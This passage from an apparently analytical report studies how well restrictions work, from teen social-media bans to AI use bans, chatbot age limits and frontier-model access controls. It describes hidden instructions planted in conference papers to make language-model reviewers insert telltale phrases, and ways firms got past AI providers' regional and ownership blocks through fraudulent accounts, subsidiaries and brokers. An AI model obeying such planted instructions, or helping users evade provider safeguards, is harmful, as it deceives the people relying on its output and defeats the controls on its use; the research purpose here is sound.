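There is also causal evidence on behavior. Barwick and colleagues studied phone records from a Chinese university that also assigned roommates at random. Students couldn't choose roommates like themselves, so homophily can't explain the result. When roommates used apps for about 3.5 more hours a day (one standard deviation), a student's own use rose by 5.8%, or about 14 minutes for someone who spends four hours a day on apps.

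That effect is real but much smaller than the 44-point gap between Australian teenagers with many friends online and those with few. The two aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese study measured how long people used apps, not whether they used them at all, and a roommate isn't necessarily a close friend. Peer influence can also support a restriction and extend its effect to people it doesn't cover. When China's limits on minors led students' friends to cut back on games, the students played less too, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

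### Ukraine's block on VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine's government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook and one of the most popular websites in the country. Using a VPN to reach it remained legal. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) treats the sudden block as a natural experiment. It compares users in mainland Ukraine within 50 km of Crimea with users in Crimea, where the block didn't apply. Before the block, activity on both sides of the border followed similar trends.

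At least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging on a month or more after the block, according to Golovchenko on The Journal of Politics blog (2021), so compliance was at most about 10%. But users posted far less than before. Those with strong political and social ties to Russia, who had the most reason to stay and to resent the block, cut back at least as much as everyone else.

Golovchenko concludes that inconvenience reduced use. Switching on a VPN added a few seconds to each visit, and people found that tiresome whatever they thought of the government. If that is right, use can fall across a whole network because everyone faces the same obstacle, without anyone copying their friends. Similarly, groups of Australian friends may all have stayed because none of them faced an obstacle.

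Peers may still have contributed. When everyone posts a little less, there is less to read, and each person has less reason to visit. Golovchenko's comparison can't fully separate this effect from the inconvenience of using a VPN. If the users' social ties to Russia included friends living there, that would be some evidence for inconvenience, because those friends could post as freely as before and the Ukrainian users still withdrew.

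The longer-term results look more like friends leaving together. Analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles the following year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). The number of active users had fallen to a third, and those who remained were more closely connected to each other and more hostile to Ukraine. The least committed users leaving one by one could also have produced this pattern. The hostility of those who stayed also suggests that attitudes mattered more after a year than in the first month.

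Ukraine's block strengthened with time, whereas compliance in Australia seems to have weakened. A likely reason is that the Ukrainian block slightly inconvenienced every user at every visit. An Australian teenager who opens a new account with a false birthdate is inconvenienced only once, and one whom no platform has checked isn't inconvenienced at all. Golovchenko also thinks that such a block needs a similar service that isn't banned. Ukrainians could move to Facebook, but an Australian 14-year-old can't move there from Instagram, because the age limit covers both.

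### Studies that could settle it

The most direct test would remove a teenager's friends from a platform while leaving the teenager's own account open. Platforms already remove accounts in waves, so a regulator could ask them to set the order by lottery. In the first month, the platforms might close every account they believe to be underage at some schools, half of them at others, and none at the rest. If friends cause use, then at schools where more accounts were closed, pupils who still have accounts should use the platforms less, and removed pupils should be slower to come back. If use falls only among the pupils whose accounts were closed, the regulator's explanation is enough. Varying the share of accounts closed would also show whether there is a tipping point and roughly where it lies.

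Such a lottery would be awkward to run because platforms would have to link accounts to schools, and the Act doesn't excuse them for leaving up an account they know to be underage. But face-estimation systems pass some 15-year-olds by mistake and reject others, largely by chance. Comparing the friends of those who passed with the friends of those who were rejected would come close to a random experiment, and the platforms already hold the data.

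Researchers could test for peer effects without the platforms' help by comparing 15-year-olds born a few days apart who are in different grades because their birthdays fall on either side of the school-entry date. Both are banned, but the one in the higher grade has many more classmates who are already 16. If peers matter, that child should use the platforms more. Older classmates could encourage use even without a ban, so researchers would need to check whether the gap grew after December 2025.

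To avoid relying on teenagers' guesses about their friends, researchers could ask pupils to name their friends, survey those friends too, and repeat this every few months to see who left and who returned first. The June follow-up allows a limited version of this test, because the team could check whether the teenagers who had quit by April returned sooner if more of their friends had stayed. But if about a third of the 93 repeat respondents were off the platforms in April, as in the full sample, the test would include only about 30 people.

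In *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK government's technology department, DSIT, families of 13- to 17-year-olds tried restrictions at home for a month while the teenagers' friends carried on as usual. Many of the teenagers felt cut off, especially from Snapchat group chats. Still, most of those who had to remove the apps did so, although some then used laptops or old phones. Friends' continued use evidently made quitting unpleasant but not impossible, at least for volunteers who knew it would last a month and received an incentive.

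A trial in Bradford will instead randomly assign entire school year groups either to use an app that limits social media or to carry on as normal. The limits might be an hour a day and a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. The research programme running the trial, Born in Bradford, planned to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and begin the full trial in autumn 2026. A second trial, registered with ISRCTN as *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, randomly assigned schools in England and Wales to get an app that rewards pupils for cutting down together. The app shares its name with the company Bursztyn runs.

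Both trials can show whether restricting a group works, but neither isolates the effect of friends. Pupils in the restricted schools get the app and are also among others using it, so either could cause a fall in use. A third set of schools, where only a few pupils in each class had the app, would separate the two effects.

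## What happened when people were told not to use AI tools

Since 2023, governments, employers and scientific conferences have told various groups not to use AI tools, and researchers have measured some of the results. This evidence is about AI itself, so it doesn't rely on analogies with Instagram or online games. But it is hard to collect, because people usually break these rules in private and only the company that runs the chatbot has a record. Most researchers infer AI use from the text or code people produce, so their estimates are only as accurate as that inference.

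### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, arguing that the company had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models. OpenAI closed ChatGPT, its four-month-old chatbot, to users in Italy and reopened it four weeks later, after addressing the authority's concerns.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's block on ChatGPT by comparing about 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site that hosts code and logs every change. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the share publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The economists suggested that developers lost time finding ways round the block.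 But only about 2.4% of these developers published a release on a typical day, and the other three measures of activity showed no clear change.

The result did not hold in a larger sample. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain and followed more than 36,000 developers for four working days before and four after the ban began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and tasks). Developers with newer accounts became slightly more productive, perhaps because the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave novices faulty code.

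The lack of an overall effect may be because developers got round the block or switched to tools that still worked, such as GitHub's own coding assistant. ChatGPT may also have contributed little to their work in early 2023. The gain among newer developers suggests that at least some people lost access, since otherwise nothing would have changed for them.

Some evidence suggests that people evaded the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy in the days after the ban began, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the ban, shows that VPN searches stayed high until the ban ended, then returned to normal. These figures cover everyone in Italy, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which would have confined some of the evasion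 to people's own devices.

The Italian case therefore loosely fits the demand explanation. The location check was easy to evade, and demand for ChatGPT was high enough to cause a visible rise in searches. But nobody measured ChatGPT use, so compliance can't be calculated, and the studies did not examine the role of peers. Programmers also rely on AI far more now than they did then, so a similar suspension would probably cause more disruption and more evasion.

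### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Some restrictions have lasted much longer than Italy's. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, one of many regional limits that AI companies set. At first, users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account.

In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy tested whether scientists in those countries used ChatGPT anyway. They took summaries of scientific papers from before ChatGPT's release, asked it to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. At the time, ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", which made its editing fairly easy to spot. The researchers then ran the classifier on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

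The classifier makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers posted before ChatGPT existed, when the figure should have been close to zero. These false alarms were no more common overall in the restricted countries, so they can't explain higher use there. A larger problem is that the classifier detects only the polishing of a paper's summary, so it counts a scientist in Texas who uses ChatGPT to write code but not prose as a non-user.

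The table gives the gap between countries without and with access, in percentage points. A positive number means more use where ChatGPT was unavailable.

| Papers posted | Biology and medicine | Computing, physics and related fields |
|---|---|---|
| First ten weeks after ChatGPT's release | 0.0 | −2.1 (could be chance) |
| Release to March 2024 | +7.9 | +2.2 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Bao and colleagues chose those weeks because ChatGPT had no major public rival yet, so any AI use they detected was almost certainly ChatGPT. But scientists had barely begun to use it, and a restriction can't produce a visible gap when almost nobody anywhere is using the product. In biology and medicine, the flagged share started at about 2.6%, hardly above the false-alarm rate.

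The second row has the opposite weakness, because some of the later use in China broke no restriction. Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot legally available to the Chinese public, opened at the end of August 2023. The most useful figures are from earlier that month, when the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access.

The compliance formula gives 1 − 22/11, or −100%, when the second group is the comparison. Since the restriction can hardly have doubled use, the comparison group must be wrong. Chinese scientists usually have to publish in a foreign language, so they had more to gain from a tool that polishes English. Bao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was about equal in the first ten weeks and about two points higher in the restricted countries over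 the whole period, which implies compliance of roughly zero. This comparison is better, but it assumes that Chinese and South Korean scientists were equally keen on ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether they were.

Bao and colleagues attribute this to a fast-growing trade in ready-made accounts and intermediary services, though they didn't measure that trade. If they are right, their findings fit a combination of demand and a weak check on access. Scientists had a strong professional reason to get around the restriction, could buy a way to do it, and rarely thought of any law they broke as a moral issue. The team acknowledges that scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds.

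The same test would not work today. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024, and Chinese scientists can now polish their English with a domestic model, so a flagged paper from Shanghai no longer suggests that anyone got past a restriction.

### Asking crowd workers not to use it

Sometimes the only restriction on using AI is a request not to. Researchers often pay people on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk to do small tasks, and they usually want the answers to come from humans. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise a text when nobody had told them not to.

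A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested how a rule would change AI use. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they asked 720 people on Prolific to summarise medical research, randomly varying the instructions and how hard it was to copy the text into a chatbot. One group saw a hint to write "in your own words", and another saw an explicit request not to use language models. Some people saw the text as an image, and for others the page disabled copying and pasting. A classifier trained on human and AI summaries then estimated how many people in each group had used AI.

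| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Mild hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicit request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With the top-left figure as the baseline, the explicit request alone produced about 13% compliance (1 − 24.0/27.6). Adding either obstacle raised it to a little over 40%. Each group had only about 80 people, so the individual figures could be off by five to seven points, but the general pattern held when the team pooled the groups. The hint had no detectable effect by this measure.

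This is good evidence that both the effort of breaking a rule and the wish to follow it affect compliance, even when nobody threatens a penalty. In the evasion formula, the obstacles raised *c* and the request raised *m*. Demand mattered too. People who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 points more likely to use it here. Peer influence can explain little of the result, since crowd workers don't see one another's work.

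Veselovsky and colleagues also asked participants whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 31 people they had identified as almost certain users, based on impossibly fast completion times or stray text pasted from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it. The explicit request not to use ChatGPT may also have made people less candid. Among participants who faced no obstacle to using it, the request cut admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The self-reports vary a lot between groups, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they are a reason to expect surveys to underestimate banned AI use.

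The obstacles are less effective now. The team noted within weeks that new tools could read images and work without copying and pasting, and today's chatbots do both easily. Disabling copy and paste also made AI use harder to detect, because pasted text was one of the best clues.

### Rules at work

Employers can discipline staff, so their rules should be more effective than a request to a stranger. Some companies began with outright bans. Samsung barred its staff from generative AI in 2023 after learning that employees had put confidential source code into a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). ("Shadow AI" is the industry's term for AI tools that staff use without approval.) In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024) found that workers often named employer restrictions as a barrier to using it.

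Workplace bans on chatbots had become rare by late 2024. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a survey from that time of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots affect strongly, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, 21% allowed them and 43% encouraged them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one at work and 28% used one daily.

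That survey is now dated, but it shows how easily someone could overstate compliance with a workplace ban. Suppose 30% of the staff at a firm with a ban use chatbots. Compliance would be 68% measured against the 93%, but only 27% against the 41%. The lower baseline is more realistic, because an employer that dropped its ban would not necessarily start buying software and running courses.

More recent surveys measure rule-breaking but not compliance. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. But the 44% covers all kinds of policy, so it may include people at firms with no ban who broke a rule by, for example, putting a client's name into an approved chatbot.

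Lira, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI*, asked more directly. Gallup surveyed nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 for the study in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). About 16% said they had used AI when someone had specifically told them not to (The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI*). The newsletter took this as evidence that bans can be futile, but the number doesn't show that, because many respondents may never have faced a ban. If 80% had, a fifth of those who faced one broke it, but if only 30% had, more than half did.

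Higher figures tend to come from companies with something to sell. In a survey by PagerDuty, a software company, 66% of office workers said they had used AI tools at work that they thought their employer did not permit (TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*). The 16% and 66% figures differ partly because the respondents' ages and the questions were different, and neither figure measures the effect of a typical ban.

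Interviews are better at showing why people break the rules. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that did not allow generative AI. Some of them admitted to using it secretly. An AI assistant can replace a long series of key presses for someone who relies on a screen reader, so working without one is much harder for them than for a sighted colleague. One participant, who sometimes managed others, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use because the work seemed to improve. Like the Australian parents who helped their children keep their accounts, this person could have supported the rule but didn't.

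### Competition with colleagues

Peers can influence AI use at work, but differently from friends on a social network. A chatbot can draft a report equally well whether or not anyone else in the office uses one. But when a colleague starts using it, the standard by which the boss judges everyone changes.

Suppose two analysts are competing for a promotion that goes to whoever finishes more reports, and a banned chatbot would let either of them finish two more a month. If both or neither use it, they have an equal chance. If only one uses it, she gets the promotion. So each does better by using the chatbot, whatever the other does.

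Compliance with a social network ban can in principle reach a tipping point, where enough friends have left that it sustains itself. In an office, workers worry less about falling behind when their colleagues obey an AI ban, but they can still get ahead by breaking it. Even a firm where everyone complies would therefore need some way to detect cheating, unless its workers care more about fitting in than getting ahead or the tool doesn't improve their work.

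Fortune mentions young people's anxiety about keeping up with peers who use AI, which fits this account but doesn't test it. A test would need to vary how many of a person's colleagues use a banned tool and see whether that person starts using it. The Danish survey can't separate the influence of colleagues from that of managers, because workplaces with many users also differ from others in what their managers encourage.

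### A randomised ban for peer reviewers

The best evidence on an AI ban comes from scientists who review one another's papers. Reviewing is usually unpaid and anonymous, so unlike the two analysts, reviewers gain little from outperforming each other. Their main temptation to use AI is to save time.

Early evidence from medical journals suggested that a ban might have a short-lived effect. The American Association for Cancer Research prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on reviews for its ten journals. The number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban began. They describe this as a fall of more than half, but it is a fall of about a quarter. The number then started rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged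 4.8% of reviews. AI use was growing quickly everywhere, so the ban may have kept use lower than it would otherwise have been, but we can't tell without a comparison group.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned all its reviewers from using AI in 2025. The detector in *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) still flagged 35.5% of that year's reviews, although a second detector generally flagged fewer. In 2026, reviewers could say whether they preferred a complete ban on language models or a looser rule that let them use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. About half were happy with either.

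In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 of the flexible reviewers to either a ban on AI tools or a looser rule. They then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial detector, which classified 48.2% of reviews as entirely human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. Because assignment was random, the ban very probably caused the 13-point gap.

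Two other estimates of compliance at the same conference differ greatly. One comes from an anonymous survey that asked reviewers whether they had used AI. The other comes from a trap that the organisers set in the papers under the ban and, for comparison, in those under the looser rule.

| Measure | AI use under the ban | AI use under the looser rule | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (randomised reviewers) | 51.8% of reviews | 64.6% of reviews | 20% |
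| Survey | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers | 75% |
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews | 48% |

The rates in the last column are relative to AI use under the looser rule. That rule also restricted AI, so the rates measure the extra effect of a complete ban. Allowing only for chance, the 20% estimate from the detector could be anywhere from about 11% to 28%.

The survey's 75% compliance figure is almost certainly too high. Reviewers had mostly been able to choose their rule, so those under the ban included many who dislike AI. Only about 7% of the conference's reviewers answered, and the survey left out reviewers the organisers had caught. Some respondents may not have told the truth, as with the crowd workers. False alarms by the detector could also widen the gap between the two estimates, but can't explain all of it. For the detector's figures to be consistent with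 75% compliance, it would have to flag nearly half of the reviews written without AI. The detector that Evanko and Di Natale used flagged only four of 12,908 reviews from before ChatGPT.

The detector's 20% may understate compliance, though. If some reviewers used ordinary grammar software that leaves traces of AI, the detector would count them as breaking the rule, even though the ban tolerated inadvertent use. The detector may also miss light polishing, which the looser rule allowed and which was probably common under it. That would make the baseline too low, so compliance with the ban would look lower than it was.

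The hidden phrases catch a narrower offence. The organisers put instructions in each paper, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, telling the model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a human using both by accident was negligible. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this mostly catches people who give the whole paper to a chatbot and copy its answer with little editing. Reviewers under the ban did this about half as often as the others, but the two groups were not randomly assigned, so some of that difference would probably have existed without the ban.

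The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of these, 398 had papers of their own at the conference that depended on their reviewing, and the organisers rejected all 497 of those papers. That is a heavy penalty for a young researcher, and far heavier than any an Australian teenager faces. But the chance of being caught was small. The trap flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban. If between a fifth and a half of those reviews involved AI, it caught somewhere between three and seven in every hundred that did. The method was also public knowledge for most of the reviewing period, so careful users could avoid it.

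Reviewers seem to have complied more because they accepted the rule than because they were afraid. Of those who explained in the survey why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned the conference's policy. Many also said that they distrusted AI's judgement or thought that authors deserved a human reader. Reviewers who admitted using AI more than was appropriate commonly cited an excessive workload, lack of time and doubt about where the limits were. The detector results are also consistent with this explanation. Reviewers who had asked for the ban wrote 59% of their reviews without AI, compared with 47% for those who were under the ban but would have accepted either rule. Part of that gap arises because people who ask for a ban tend to like AI less.

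Limits on particular uses were harder to enforce. Under the looser rule, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one use that it expressly prohibited, such as asking AI for a paper's weaknesses. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that detectors can't reliably distinguish a human review polished by AI from one written by AI. A complete ban is simple to understand, but reviewers who obey it spend more time working than those who don't.

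Strict enforcement can also reduce goodwill. When reviewers for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, discovered hidden instructions in the papers they were reviewing, several complained publicly. The computer scientist Sören Auer wrote that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on (The Transmitter). Others defended the practice. Under Tyler's theory of legitimacy, people who feel the organisers treated them as suspects should be less willing to obey next time, but nobody has compared reviewers' behaviour before and after they learned of a trap.

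### Age limits on chatbots

Age limits on AI chatbots are newer, and there is little evidence about whether they work. After a series of lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit (Fortune (2025)). They could keep their accounts and make videos and stories.

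Character.AI had to work out who was under 18. It said it would introduce a new age-assurance system, and at first it judged users' ages partly from the type of character they talked to (EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*). By that test, a 17-year-old who prefers characters popular with adults would pass as an adult. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the checks as soon as the company announced them.

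The three explanations lead to different predictions here. Teenagers talk to characters alone, so stopping doesn't cut them off from their friends. If peers are the main reason that Australian teenagers stay on social media, teenagers should comply more with an age limit on chatbots than with Australia's limit on social media. Strong demand should make the most devoted users comply less, because they may feel attached to a character they can't find elsewhere. Reducing hours gradually may have helped, because people seem more likely to evade a sudden block than a slow withdrawal, as Hobbs and Roberts argued about Instagram in China. Users who only wanted company or entertainment had many other chatbots to try.

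No public measurement seems able to settle this. Character.AI has not published the share of its under-18 users who kept chatting, whether by passing as adults or because the system misjudged their age. Before the limit, the American non-profit Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions (Deccan Herald), but that figure covers every company's products and includes people who tried one once. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Character.AI's younger users moved to a competitor.

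OpenAI chose to restrict what teenagers can do with ChatGPT instead of excluding them. It announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages, and in January 2026 it began to introduce the system, which relies on signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Accounts that appear to belong to under-18s get stricter limits on topics such as sexual role-play and self-harm, and adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age. Teenagers have less reason to evade this check than a full ban, because ChatGPT will still help with their homework. The few who want the restricted material have just as much reason to evade it. To test the system independently, researchers would need to see which version of ChatGPT it gives to a group of teenagers whose ages they know.

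Most laws on companion chatbots don't set an age limit either. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break, and that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours. Companies must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from these users. Because these requirements cover only users a company knows are minors, companies have less reason to check ages. A company that never asks can more easily say it didn't know. A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 proposed requiring age verification and barring minors from AI companions. To judge whether any such law works, researchers would need to know how many teenagers used companions before it took effect, which services they used, and how many switched to another service.

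## Which findings carry over to limits on frontier models

Age limits on chatbots mainly protect the people they exclude, while limits on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, mainly protect everyone else. Governments and companies fear that such a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, or help a foreign rival build its own model. Limits on these models can fail because of one person even if nearly everyone obeys them, so some results from Australia, China and Britain are more useful here than others.

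### How companies limit access

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use several kinds of limit, often at the same time.

| Type of limit | Example from 2026 | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Regional block | Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia | Where the user is |
| Ownership bar | Anthropic refuses firms that owners in those countries control | Who controls the customer |
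| Identity verification | Anthropic asks some users for a document and a face scan | Who the user is |
| Trusted access | OpenAI relaxes its hacking safeguards for vetted security workers | Who the user is and what work they do |
| Selected release | In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to chosen cyber defenders | Whether the customer is on a list |
| Reseller review | OpenAI reviews services that pass on its models | Whether the go-between has safeguards |

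Anthropic's regional rule excludes anyone physically in an unsupported region, any company registered in one, and that company's employees even if they work elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). It also excludes companies anywhere if people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake. Russian media reported this as a new ban in November 2026, but the list of supported countries hadn't changed since May. Anthropic had explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of that autumn's revisions only clarified existing rules.

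Anthropic introduced the ownership bar in September 2025 because some groups were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. It applies to firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)). Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force firms under their control to share data and work with intelligence agencies. It also feared that such firms would use Claude to speed up their own AI development, as The Decoder reported.

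OpenAI's main trusted-access programme, Daybreak, is for cybersecurity. Ordinary customers can use many of the same models, but the models refuse more of their requests about hacking. An individual applicant has to show government ID, pass a "know your customer" check like those banks use, and register a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, existing members had until 1 September 2026 to get a key. OpenAI's help page now gives 1 October, so the company seems to have extended the deadline by a month.

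OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Members of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals from two of the GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, while a third, Astra, keeps its normal safeguards. Organisations in the higher tier, Red, can get fewer refusals from Astra and can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from internet addresses on an approved list. Even then, OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request that looks dangerous. The company's system card for GPT-5 (2025) described a similar programme that gives vetted life scientists less restricted versions of its models.

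Some customers reach a model through another company. A model router, for example, passes each request on to one of several AI companies, which may see only the router and not the user. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required such services to pass a review, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations (EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*). Anthropic applies its *Usage Policy* (2026) to people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers, but relies partly on those companies to identify them.

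### Who chooses the customers

Until mid-2026, AI companies decided who got their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, first showed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a handful of partners under Project Glasswing. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described companies' participation as voluntary.

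The limits that followed didn't look very voluntary. Within two weeks, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, probably because it couldn't quickly tell which of its customers were American. Pornhub similarly blocked all visitors in most states with age-check laws. When a rule depends on a fact the provider doesn't know, the simplest way to comply is to block everyone.

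On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI expected to offer the model more widely within weeks, and said a government process like this shouldn't become "the long-term default".

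The government's role in limiting access is still unclear. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Companies also want to join a "trusted partner" programme for early access to the most advanced models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about it.

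No American statute seems to require AI companies in general to verify their customers' identities, but China's 2023 rules on AI-generated media require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish.

Secrecy could weaken compliance if Tyler is right that fair procedures matter, because a company that has lost access cannot judge the fairness of a procedure it has never seen. Large firms that need the government's goodwill may obey anyway.

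### What has got past the limits

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used the exchanges for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies apply to their own models, but it objected that the three had broken its terms of service and its regional block to copy another company's model.

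In a June letter to the Senate banking committee, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba, the Chinese technology giant, had carried out the largest campaign Anthropic knew of to illicitly extract Claude's capabilities (AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)). The letter cited about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company was asking policymakers for help against such campaigns at the time.

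The letter's figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a per-account cap strict enough to stop the campaign would have annoyed a lot of paying customers. To catch a similar campaign, a company has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are connected.

Chinese companies also got around the ownership bar. In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced it, the Financial Times reported that companies including Ant Financial were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without authorisation (The News International, *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI*, 2026). Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also names ByteDance and describes access through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic responded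 by stepping up detection. By October, brokers in China were reselling access to domestic users on a growing underground market (IANS, *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, 2026).

These reports show that people got through, but they don't give a compliance rate. Anthropic can count the accounts it caught but not the ones it missed, and nobody knows how many people in China would use Claude if they could sign up. The scientists' preprints had the same problem, though a classifier could at least examine their text.

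Identity checks have also shut out people who seem to be eligible. In October, Russian citizens living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia complained online that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Anthropic's regional policy doesn't mention citizenship, and the company hadn't commented when Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) appeared. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. The complaints come from users' own posts, so Anthropic may have had other reasons for closing the accounts.

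OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to apply again. It gave no details of the fault, so it isn't clear whether it had wrongly admitted anyone.

### Where the earlier findings fit

Most of these failures resemble ones Australia's regulator has seen. A fraudulent account gets a user past the checks, as a false birthdate does. A broker provides access much as an older sister does when she lends a child her account, but for money and to a great many people at once. If China's experience with limits on gaming is a guide, borrowed accounts will become more common as AI companies tighten their checks.

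Providers' efforts have also been uneven. OpenAI began asking some business customers for ID in April 2025, but the analyst Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users. One person's document could so stand for a whole company. OpenAI began reviewing model routers more than a year and a half later. Some of what people now call evasion was probably use that nobody checked, as in Australia.

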